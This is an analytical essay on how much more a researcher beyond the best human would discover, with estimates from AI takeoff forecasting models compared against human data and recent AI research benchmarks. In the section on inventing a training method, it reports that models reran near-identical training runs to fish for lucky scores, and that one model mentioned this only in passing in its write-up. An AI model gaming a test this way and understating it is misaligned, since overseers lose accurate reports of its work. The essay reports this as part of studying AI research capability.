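Data on people stop at the best living researchers. Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate how much more a researcher beyond that level would discover, because AI systems that do AI research help to build their own successors. Suppose each unit of extra research ability lets the next generation of systems gain another k units. If k is 0.5, the first unit leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds two units. If k is 1.2, each gain is larger than the last, and progress speeds up until something else stops it. k depends partly on how much more a more capable researcher discovers.

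In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an early statement of the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return AI systems would get from using their thinking to improve AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites his paper as a qualitative argument for a fast takeoff, meaning rapid progress from automated research to AI far beyond human ability. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project prefer quantitative estimates, though they admit that many of their numbers are guesses.

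In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that AI systems able to replace the best human researchers would make software progress 25 times as fast as humans alone, and that superintelligent AI researchers would make it 250 times as fast. They also guess that humans alone would need 95 years to get from the first kind of system to AI that is much better than any human at every cognitive task, though their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of work would take less than five months. If ability beyond the best human added nothing, the pace would stay at 25 times and the same work would take nearly four years.

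### The AI Futures Project's model of research taste

The AI Futures Project measures research taste by how much computing power a researcher needs for experiments. A researcher with twice a colleague's taste makes the same progress with half as much, because she chooses better experiments or draws more accurate conclusions from them. Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems against human experts, uses a similar definition.

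In the project's model, taste multiplies the value of a company's experiments:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. T is the company's research taste, X is how much experimenting its coders and computers can do, and β is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The proportional growth rate of S is TX/S^β.

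Suppose X stays fixed and each doubling of S brings m doublings of taste, so that T is proportional to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of software efficiency faster than the one before. Under Lifland's original settings, the chance of this was 38%. A revision in August 2026 lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs by accounting for the time it takes to train new systems.

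Differences between human researchers help set m. The forecasters assume that taste among a company's human researchers is lognormal, so each SD multiplies it by the same factor. In December 2025 they estimated that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. That means each SD multiplies taste by about 1.55, and an AI system nine SDs above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives newer values, and the per-SD and nine-SD columns below are calculated from them.

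| Forecaster | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Multiple per SD | Taste at nine SDs | How fast AI systems gain taste (model setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 4 | 1.59 | 64 | 2.3 |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 1.59 | 64 | 3 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 1.63 | 82 | 2.69 |

The effect of a small change in the human ratio grows quickly with the number of SDs extrapolated. Raising the ratio from 3.7 to 4.35 increases the estimate by 18% at three SDs and by over 60% at nine.

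Such ratios first came from a survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times when the question covered taste alone. Their superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best gaps above the best human, so squaring 3.25 gives the roughly tenfold step between their two kinds of AI researcher.

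A later survey of 12 people bears on the assumption that each SD multiplies taste by the same amount. From the answers, the forecasters calculated how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top, and divided this by the rise per SD between the median and the top. A constant multiple would give a ratio of 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. The respondents therefore saw no flattening towards the top, but they were giving impressions of their colleagues, and the forecasters advise a great deal of caution. The assumed number of researchers also affects the multiple. The best of 100 people is about 2.3 SDs above the median, so an advantage of 3.7 times would mean about 1.75 per SD instead of 1.55.

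The model also has an upper limit on taste. Each further SD is worth less as AI systems approach the limit, but this hardly matters within the human range. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that the best possible choice of experiments was at least 1,000 times better than the best humans'. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.55, an AI system would reach 1,000 times the best human's level at about 16 SDs above the best human, so a limit that high would barely change the result at nine SDs above the median.

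The model is weaker in how it combines researchers. It treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, and lets AI systems replace the people they surpass. With a lognormal spread and a top researcher at 3.7 times the median, the average is only 1.1 times the median, so replacing everyone with AI systems as good as the top researcher would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4. But the best researchers at a real company often decide what everyone else works on. The more they already do this, the less the company gains from automating taste up to their level.

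According to Lifland and colleagues, estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, imply that by November 2026 AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model from August had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. A simple extrapolation of research taste now gives a date of July or September 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. The forecasters are still working out why the model was wrong. The faster start does not show that the assumed gain per SD is correct, because faster coding could also have caused it.

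### Converting AI progress into better researchers

Applying a multiple per SD to AI systems requires an estimate of how many SDs they will gain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run three times as many copies of an AI researcher, each 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 SDs better. Effective compute is the computing power that would be needed for the same performance without better software, so improved algorithms count as extra computing power.

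The essay's median estimate is a millionfold increase in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That is six tenfold steps, which would add 7.2 SDs. Since the AI systems would start slightly below the best humans, they would end about six SDs above them. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.55, they would have about 14 times the best human's taste.

The 1.2 SDs come from loosely related comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.9 SDs higher on several American exams. Human brain size suggests a much larger gain. A brain 12% larger than average is one SD above average in size and goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. Extrapolating to a brain ten times the average size would give a gain of six SDs. Redwood Research gives more weight to the AI results.

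Examination SDs are measured among people who take the examinations, while the factor of 1.55 per SD is for researchers at one company. Among people with IQs above 120, the SD of IQ is about 0.4 of the whole population's. If the same ratio held for AI researchers and the scale carried over to taste, a gain of 1.2 examination SDs would equal three researcher SDs and multiply taste by 3.7 instead of about 1.7. Redwood Research acknowledges the mismatch but doubts that it matters much compared with the other errors.

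The essay also considers measuring improvement by rank, with each tenfold step moving an AI system up by a factor of 20, for example from the 2,000th best in a field to the 100th best. Beyond first place, the system is compared with the best person on several imaginary Earths. After six steps, the AI systems would be as good at AI research as the best person on ten million Earths. This is a much smaller gain than six SDs. In a field of two million people with normally distributed ability, the best person on ten million Earths is only about 2.5 SDs above the best person on one, and would have about three times that person's taste, whereas the projected gain using SDs is 14 times. Redwood Research prefers SDs because improvement under the rank model seems too slow above the human range, though the rank model may fit better close to the top.

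Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, converts gains in researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast AI could improve its own software with a fixed supply of computing power. In Tom Davidson's illustration of their model, making researchers one SD better has the same effect as tripling the number working in parallel, which speeds up progress 1.5 times. The model assumes that each further SD speeds up progress by the same factor.

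Davidson assumes that enough average researchers could match a genius, and that adding people would keep working without limit. He accepts that both assumptions are unrealistic but hopes that they roughly cancel out. They do so only if each additional SD is worth as much as the first.

His median settings imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI systems enough to make research four times as fast. He got 2.2 times when he recalculated the figure from the eight-person survey and an estimate of how much effective compute separates ordinary experts from the best. Over three tenfold increases, the original figure compounds to 64 times and the recalculated one to 11 times. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to researcher quality.

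Davidson and the AI Futures Project also disagree about r, the number of times research ability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived a value of 4 in 2025, while Davidson's estimate at the time was 1.2. For a tenfold gain in ability, cumulative effort would have to grow 1.8-fold if r is 4 and nearly sevenfold if r is 1.2. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power newer software needs to match older systems, then adds an allowance for new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the allowance is too small, because older methods might never reach some new capabilities with any amount of computing power.

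### Comparing the assumed gain with human data

The AI Futures Project's multiple is close to some of the figures from studies of people.

| SD of what | Output | Multiple per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Taste among researchers at an AI company (assumed) | Progress per unit of experimental computing power | 1.55–1.63 |
| IMO contestants' scores | Publications in mathematics | 1.3 |
| IMO contestants' scores | Citations in mathematics | 1.6 |
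| IMO contestants' estimated ability | Chance of a major science prize | 3.4–3.9 |
| Finnish conscripts' scores, near the top | Chance of inventing | 1.7 |
| Scientists' lasting citation advantage | Citations per paper | 1.6 |

The match with IMO citations is weak support for the estimate, even though one figure comes from the impressions of a few AI researchers and the other from thousands of careers. The table also includes multiples from 1.3 to 3.9, so a forecaster who had assumed any of them could have found a match.

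The SDs also come from different populations. One SD may be a few IQ points among IMO contestants, compared with 15 among Finnish conscripts, so similar multiples per SD can mean very different gains per IQ point. Nobody has published reasoning scores for the staff of AI companies, so their SD is unknown.

Agarwal and Gaule compared IMO scores, a measure of ability, with later output. The SD in the taste model is instead an SD of taste itself, so 1.55 describes how widely researchers differ in taste but not what causes the differences. Sinatra and colleagues' figure of 1.6 for scientists' lasting citation advantage is a closer parallel, because it also describes a spread in performance.

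Suppose that cognitive ability and the logarithm of taste correlate at 0.3. Someone three SDs above the median in ability would then have, on average, about 1.5 times the median researcher's taste, while someone three SDs above the median in taste has 3.7 times the median by definition. At nine SDs, the multiples are about 3.2 and 50. An AI system that gains nine SDs on reasoning tests and nothing else would have the lower multiple, while one that also acquires experience, persistence and whatever else makes up taste could have the higher one. The forecasters avoid part of this problem by estimating the growth of AI systems' taste directly, but this requires a measure of taste that extends above the best human.

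### Arguments for larger returns above the human range

Human researchers compete for the discoveries within their reach, and they have already made the easiest ones. An AI system slightly more able than anyone before it could have a whole stock of ideas to itself, because it would easily find ideas that were nearly impossible for earlier researchers. The first increase in ability beyond the best human might therefore produce more discoveries than an equal increase below that level.

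Davidson points out that the same effect should appear among people, because the best researcher in a field also has some ideas that no one else has. He suspects that comparing the very best with the tenth best would raise his estimate. The data so far give little support for this. The 12 respondents thought the multiple stayed constant up to the top, and the proportional gain in major prizes per SD was no larger between silver and gold medallists than between bronze and silver. But these comparisons are too coarse to detect an effect confined to the few best people in the world.

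It is also unclear how long the advantage would last. Thousands of equally able copies would draw on the same stock of new ideas, and once they had used it up, the next generation would have to look beyond it. Each generation would get its own windfall only if ideas stayed as plentiful at every higher level of ability.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI systems might eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could, in which case the ratio of AI to human speed would be infinite. The ratio does have no upper bound if humans would never finish. But that doesn't make the discovery infinitely valuable, and a forecaster who averages infinite ratios with ordinary ones can get almost any result.

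AI already plays some games far better than people do. Redwood Research expects that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. So the human range of skill at Go ends well below what is possible. But Go is unusually favourable to AI, because a program can play millions of games against itself at little cost and each game gives a clear result immediately, while a researcher may wait weeks for an experiment that gives an ambiguous answer.

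Kokotajlo and Lifland make a more general case for large returns, based on the human distribution. They see a heavy tail among researchers with no sign of levelling off, and think it would be a coincidence if the limit were just above the best person alive. They speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would have about ten times the research taste of today's best researcher.

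That guess is hard to reconcile with the project's later model. In a field of two million people with normally distributed ability, the best person on a thousand Earths would be about 1.2 SDs above the best on one, and the best on a million Earths about 2.2 SDs above. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.55, they would have 1.7 and 2.7 times as much taste as the best person on one Earth. Having ten times as much would require a lead of more than five SDs, or a distribution of taste with a heavier tail than the lognormal the forecasters now assume.

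AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that variation among humans is good evidence about abilities above the human range. New harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether or not it was easy to build a better brain. Similarly, breaking random parts in copies of a machine would make the copies differ widely in quality, but this wouldn't show that adding parts would improve the best one. If the argument is right, returns above the human range could still be large, but the human spread wouldn't be good evidence for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland have other evidence for large returns, including known inefficiencies in the brain and AI designers' freedom to change a system's size and learning method.

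### Arguments for smaller returns

Better researchers still have to wait for their experiments. In informal polls, AI researchers thought that having a tenth of their computing power would slow their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers at the leading companies would work at about 40% of their normal pace. They infer that a company whose staff all worked 30 times as fast with the same computers would progress only about seven times as fast.

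Taste is partly an exception, because it makes each experiment more valuable. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and cannot be sped up, faster thinking alone can at most double the pace of research. Choosing experiments three times as valuable triples progress even if the work takes as long as before. This correctly answers the claim that fixed steps cap progress, but it assumes that much better experiments exist and that the AI system can recognise them.

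Recognising them probably takes experience. Researchers develop taste partly by seeing which experiments work, and what they have learned becomes less useful as the field adopts new methods. Scarce computing power would therefore slow the development of taste as well as the experiments. AI systems could partly compensate by studying a company's records and interviewing its staff, and every copy could learn from the others' results. We don't know how far old experience carries over to new methods, and this may well vary between areas of research.

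There may also be a limit to how much a researcher can gain by choosing experiments better. Suppose a company could run any of 100 equally expensive experiments next, and 20 of them would produce equally useful results. Someone choosing at random would pick a useful experiment 20% of the time, and an excellent researcher perhaps 50%. A perfect chooser would pick one every time, which is only twice as often as the excellent researcher, however many SDs separate them.

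A more capable researcher can overcome this limit by adding experiments to the list. She might think of a method nobody had considered, or find a way to answer the same question with a tenth of the computing power. This reply is persuasive, since much of the best human research consists of such ideas. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 1,000 implies that the best researchers now get less than a thousandth of the progress that their computing power allows. They argue that there is no sign of sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and cite the survey, conversations with researchers and salary differences. Large pay gaps are weak evidence for this, because the superstar effect can produce them from small differences in ability.

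Redwood Research is more cautious. It expects that returns won't diminish immediately above the level of the best humans, but thinks they could plausibly fall sharply a little beyond it, even though no such drop appears within the human range. The gap between the best person and someone six SDs better is larger than the gap between the median professional and the best in a field of two million.

Problems will also get harder as AI systems solve the easier ones. The taste model accounts for this through β, but estimates of β rely on past human progress, which might not continue at the same rate. Harder problems reduce everyone's output, but they may also widen the gap between researchers, as in the O-ring model. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore be further ahead of humans on very hard problems than on today's, while making less progress per month.

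### Raising ability throughout a field

Human data include no one six SDs above the best human researcher, so a curve fitted to them cannot show where returns begin to rise or fall beyond the last data point. If taste kept multiplying by 1.55 per SD, it would reach about 50 times the median at nine SDs. If it instead followed that curve up to three SDs and then rose linearly, gaining as much per SD as it did over the third, it would reach only about 12 times the median. The two curves differ only beyond the human range, so a survey of 12 people could not show which is right, even in principle.

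Human data also have a gap that larger samples would not fill. Studies of individuals compare one researcher with another while the rest of the field stays the same. Better AI systems would raise ability throughout a field at once, and many measures of output cannot capture that change. The number of prizes is more or less fixed. The number of citations is partly fixed too, because the length of a paper's reference list depends mainly on custom and on how much its authors read. If every mathematician became one SD more able, theorems would probably improve, but the average mathematician would not suddenly receive 1.6 times as many citations.

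Priority widens the gap between relative and absolute output, because only the first person to solve a problem gets credit for it. Suppose two people work separately on the same ten problems, one taking ten months for each and the other eleven. If they start each problem together and the slower one gives up when beaten, the faster one publishes ten papers and the slower one none. Without the faster researcher, the field would still have had all ten results after 110 months instead of 100. A field made up entirely of researchers like the faster one would therefore advance only 10% faster than a field of researchers like the slower one. Patent counts have the same problem when firms race for the same invention.

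Comparisons of individuals can also underestimate the effect of ability, because they leave out benefits to other researchers. A mathematician who proves a useful theorem helps colleagues whose later papers don't count towards her own total, and a good research tool may save thousands of people time without earning many citations. If everyone in a field became more able, they could also make better use of one another's work. Forecasters therefore can't correct for competition simply by reducing the human figures.

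Historical changes in the ability of whole groups are hard to use as tests. Raw scores on reasoning tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, but so did the number of scientists and the money spent on research. Denmark's doubled doctoral intake is a poor test for similar reasons. The eight AI company researchers answered a question about everyone improving at once, so their answer of 6.25 times is in that respect closer to what forecasters need than any citation count. However, none of them had ever seen a company staffed entirely by its best researchers.

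## How far AI systems' test scores carry over to research

People who score high on the SAT or in olympiads later do more research than lower scorers, though neither involves doing research. This is partly because human abilities tend to be positively correlated. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people two standard deviations above the mean in the first will on average be one standard deviation above it in the second, so testing the first helps predict the second.

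Newer AI models beat older ones at most tasks, so AI systems' abilities also rise together. This pattern helps predict which of two models will be better at research, but not how either compares with a person. A model could have a gold medallist's olympiad score and a beginner's research judgement, and its successor could improve at both without closing the gap between them. The correlation found in people describes how they differ from one another, and it need not hold for a system that learned differently.

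A model's score also depends heavily on the software around it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% when testers kept the reasoning and condensed older moves instead of deleting them. Human test norms don't account for this kind of difference because people take tests with their memories intact.

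### From olympiad problems to open ones

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, just enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth, which is usually one of the two hardest. Human gold medallists who win a major science prize usually do so decades after their medal, but AI systems were settling well-known open problems within a year of these announcements.

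One of these was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, a number that grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. So for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

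The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, someone working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

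A mathematician can check such a counterexample just by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point. Terence Tao, the Fields medallist from SMPY, notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example. The model, or the person using it, must therefore have narrowed the search in some intelligent way.

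In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, briefly mentions a proof that came via Anthropic's Claude, though he had not yet covered it. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics test scores rose over the same period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. So in mathematics, skill at test problems did lead to discoveries.

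People had posed all three problems long before, and mathematicians already agreed that they were important. The AI systems had to find answers but did not have to judge which questions were worth asking, and that judgment is a large part of research taste. The successes were published without a count of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate to compare with the share of olympiad medallists who win prizes.

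### Inventing a training method

AI systems have done much worse at inventing methods for their own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which a model had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The test compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had seen the paper that introduced that method. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

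Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Sol's figure was 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the 15% figure compares it with the human method after equal time. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

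The comparison is demanding because the human method was a published success, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. But newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its results, and so did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the paper's text, so lack of ideas was not the only problem.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in another test, AI agents wrote papers on open-ended research questions, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

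### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge research ideas before anyone has tried them, a task that requires no coding or computing power. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, written by a language model and scored from 1 to 5 by ten safety researchers. The best AI model, Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Nearly all the other models were within the margin of error of chance (50%), including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

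With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark cannot rank the models reliably. But the gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, because it is about 2.5 times its standard error.

Part of the gap arises because the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that the experimenters had supplied, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

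The researchers' judgements were also unreliable, as they agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs before discussing the proposals. The benchmark therefore includes only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the LessWrong forum objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models also got few resources. The benchmark also can't show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because every disagreement with them counts as an error.

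Comparing AI proposals with the research people go on to do avoids some of these problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then measured how much of the content of papers from 2026 the proposals had anticipated. The proposals matched the human papers 18% as much as those papers matched one another. The agents often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches.

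Ideas that differ from those of human researchers are not necessarily worse, but reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. The 18% figure is weaker evidence because researchers writing in 2026 could read each other's new work, which the agents could not, and because the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

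### Where AI systems beat experts

AI systems do much better when they can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, saw its score on several benchmarks and tried again. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults.

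The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI method closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The AI methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

The agents had many more attempts, though. For each fault, the winning AI method was the best of about 150, while people submitted about four ideas and could not revise them after seeing the results. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, an AI idea would win on any one fault about 97% of the time, and on all seven more than 80% of the time. The result therefore shows that agents can find good methods cheaply by testing many ideas, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher, but not that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one. Giving the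 agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so their own starting points seem to have been no worse.

In TasteVal, the test of research taste by Sherburn and a colleague, people and models worked under more equal conditions. Each had 40 hours on one GPU to solve a fixed research problem, and the same AI coder ran everyone's experiments. The best of the two or more experts on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). All eight problems had quick feedback and a clear score.

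### Checkable and open-ended research

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. Test results so far are mostly consistent with this.

| Task | How the AI system finds out whether an idea works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problems | Proofs and counterexamples that others can check | Settled long-standing conjectures |
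| Reducing measurable faults in small models | Benchmark scores after about 30 minutes of training | Beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared |
| Designing experiments for a fixed problem | A score after each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Inventing a training method | Noisy scores from costly training runs | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Choosing between safety proposals | No feedback | 60% agreement with experts, against 77% for people |

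Checking should matter this much for two reasons. First, developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, but they have no comparable supply of research proposals with known outcomes. Second, a check lets a system make use of many ideas. Suppose a system produces 150 ideas whose quality follows a normal curve. A perfect check picks the best one, which is on average about 2.6 SDs better than a typical idea. A judge who can identify the better of two ideas 77% of the time will pick one that averages about 2.0 SDs better than typical, and a judge who is right 60% of the time will pick one that averages only 0.8 SDs better. Even with 15,000 ideas, the weaker judge would reach only about 1.2 SDs.

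These figures are illustrative, and both judges would do worse on ordinary pairs of proposals than on the clear-cut pairs in TASTE. But the figures show why a system that judges ideas poorly can still make discoveries in mathematics, where it can discard its failures.

Epoch AI's test also had a numerical score, so it does not fit a simple division into checkable and open-ended tasks. How long each check takes and how noisy its result is also seem to matter. The agents that reduced faults in small models could test a new method every half hour, while inventing a general training method requires longer and less conclusive experiments. A clear score does not guarantee originality either. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a research task with quick feedback and found that none produced a fundamentally new method, although the better models chose and interpreted their experiments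 much more skilfully.

There is less evidence that the gap is growing than that it is large. Showing growth requires repeated measurements of both kinds of task, and there are few for open-ended research. On TASTE, models showed little clear progress between October 2025 and November 2026, while AI systems improved enormously at mathematics. That is consistent with a growing gap, but the benchmark is too small to rule out moderate progress.

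### Whether judgement will catch up

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans on TASTE. They note that Fable 5 scored 69% on proposals that answered different questions, not far below the human level. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but the other models did not consistently improve.

When the game-based test ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, and its designers expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even in games that both could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra has now surpassed people by this measure. According to R&D World, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. The designers' failed prediction is a good reason not to treat any current weakness as permanent. However, a game shows the player whether a move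 worked, and open-ended research lacks that feedback.

TasteVal is closer to research. The best models' efficiency relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

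Progress inside AI companies is another argument for the counter-view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November report on Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

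This acceleration suggests that AI can be useful for research even if its judgement is poor, but people still supply much of the judgement. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The acceleration shows that AI is valuable to researchers who choose well, but not how fast research would go without those researchers.

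Judgement could improve through the same work, because every experiment an AI system runs produces an outcome that developers can use to train the next model's predictions. This should work best for questions that an experiment can answer within days. It will be slower for proposals whose value becomes clear only after years, and harder still in parts of safety research that concern the behaviour of systems nobody has built.

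### Placing an AI system on a human scale

How current AI systems compare with human researchers depends on the task, so a single number can't describe where they stand. If each SD of research taste multiplies efficiency by 1.59, as some forecasters assume, Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal puts it about 1.8 SDs above the best expert on each problem (the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 SDs). But models released within months of it were close to chance at choosing between research proposals, and experienced researchers did clearly better.

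The choice of test can greatly change a forecast. When Sherburn put the TasteVal result and its recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better taste alone would make AI progress accelerate without further computing power rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that taste on eight quickly scored problems is the same as taste at a leading AI company. Results from TASTE or Epoch AI's test would suggest a lower probability.

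An average is especially misleading if output depends on the product of several skills, as in Shockley's model of how scientists produce papers. Suppose an AI system is ten times as good as a researcher at carrying out experiments but only a twentieth as good at choosing them. The system alone would produce half as much as the researcher. If the researcher chose the experiments and the system carried them out, they would produce ten times as much as the researcher alone. Raising the system's skill at choosing experiments to the researcher's level would not help the team further, but it would make the system twenty times as productive alone.

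General measures of capability have a similar limitation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The relationship between people's test scores and their discoveries is therefore a poor basis for predicting what an AI system will achieve. Among olympiad contestants, higher scores tend to go with more interest, training and perhaps judgement, but a model's score can rise without any of these. It can also rise along with abilities no contestant has, such as testing 150 ideas in two days. A high mathematics score is now good evidence that a model can help to settle open mathematical problems, because models have done both. For other fields,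 forecasters need tests of research itself, including tests in which the system has to choose the question and wait for an ambiguous result.
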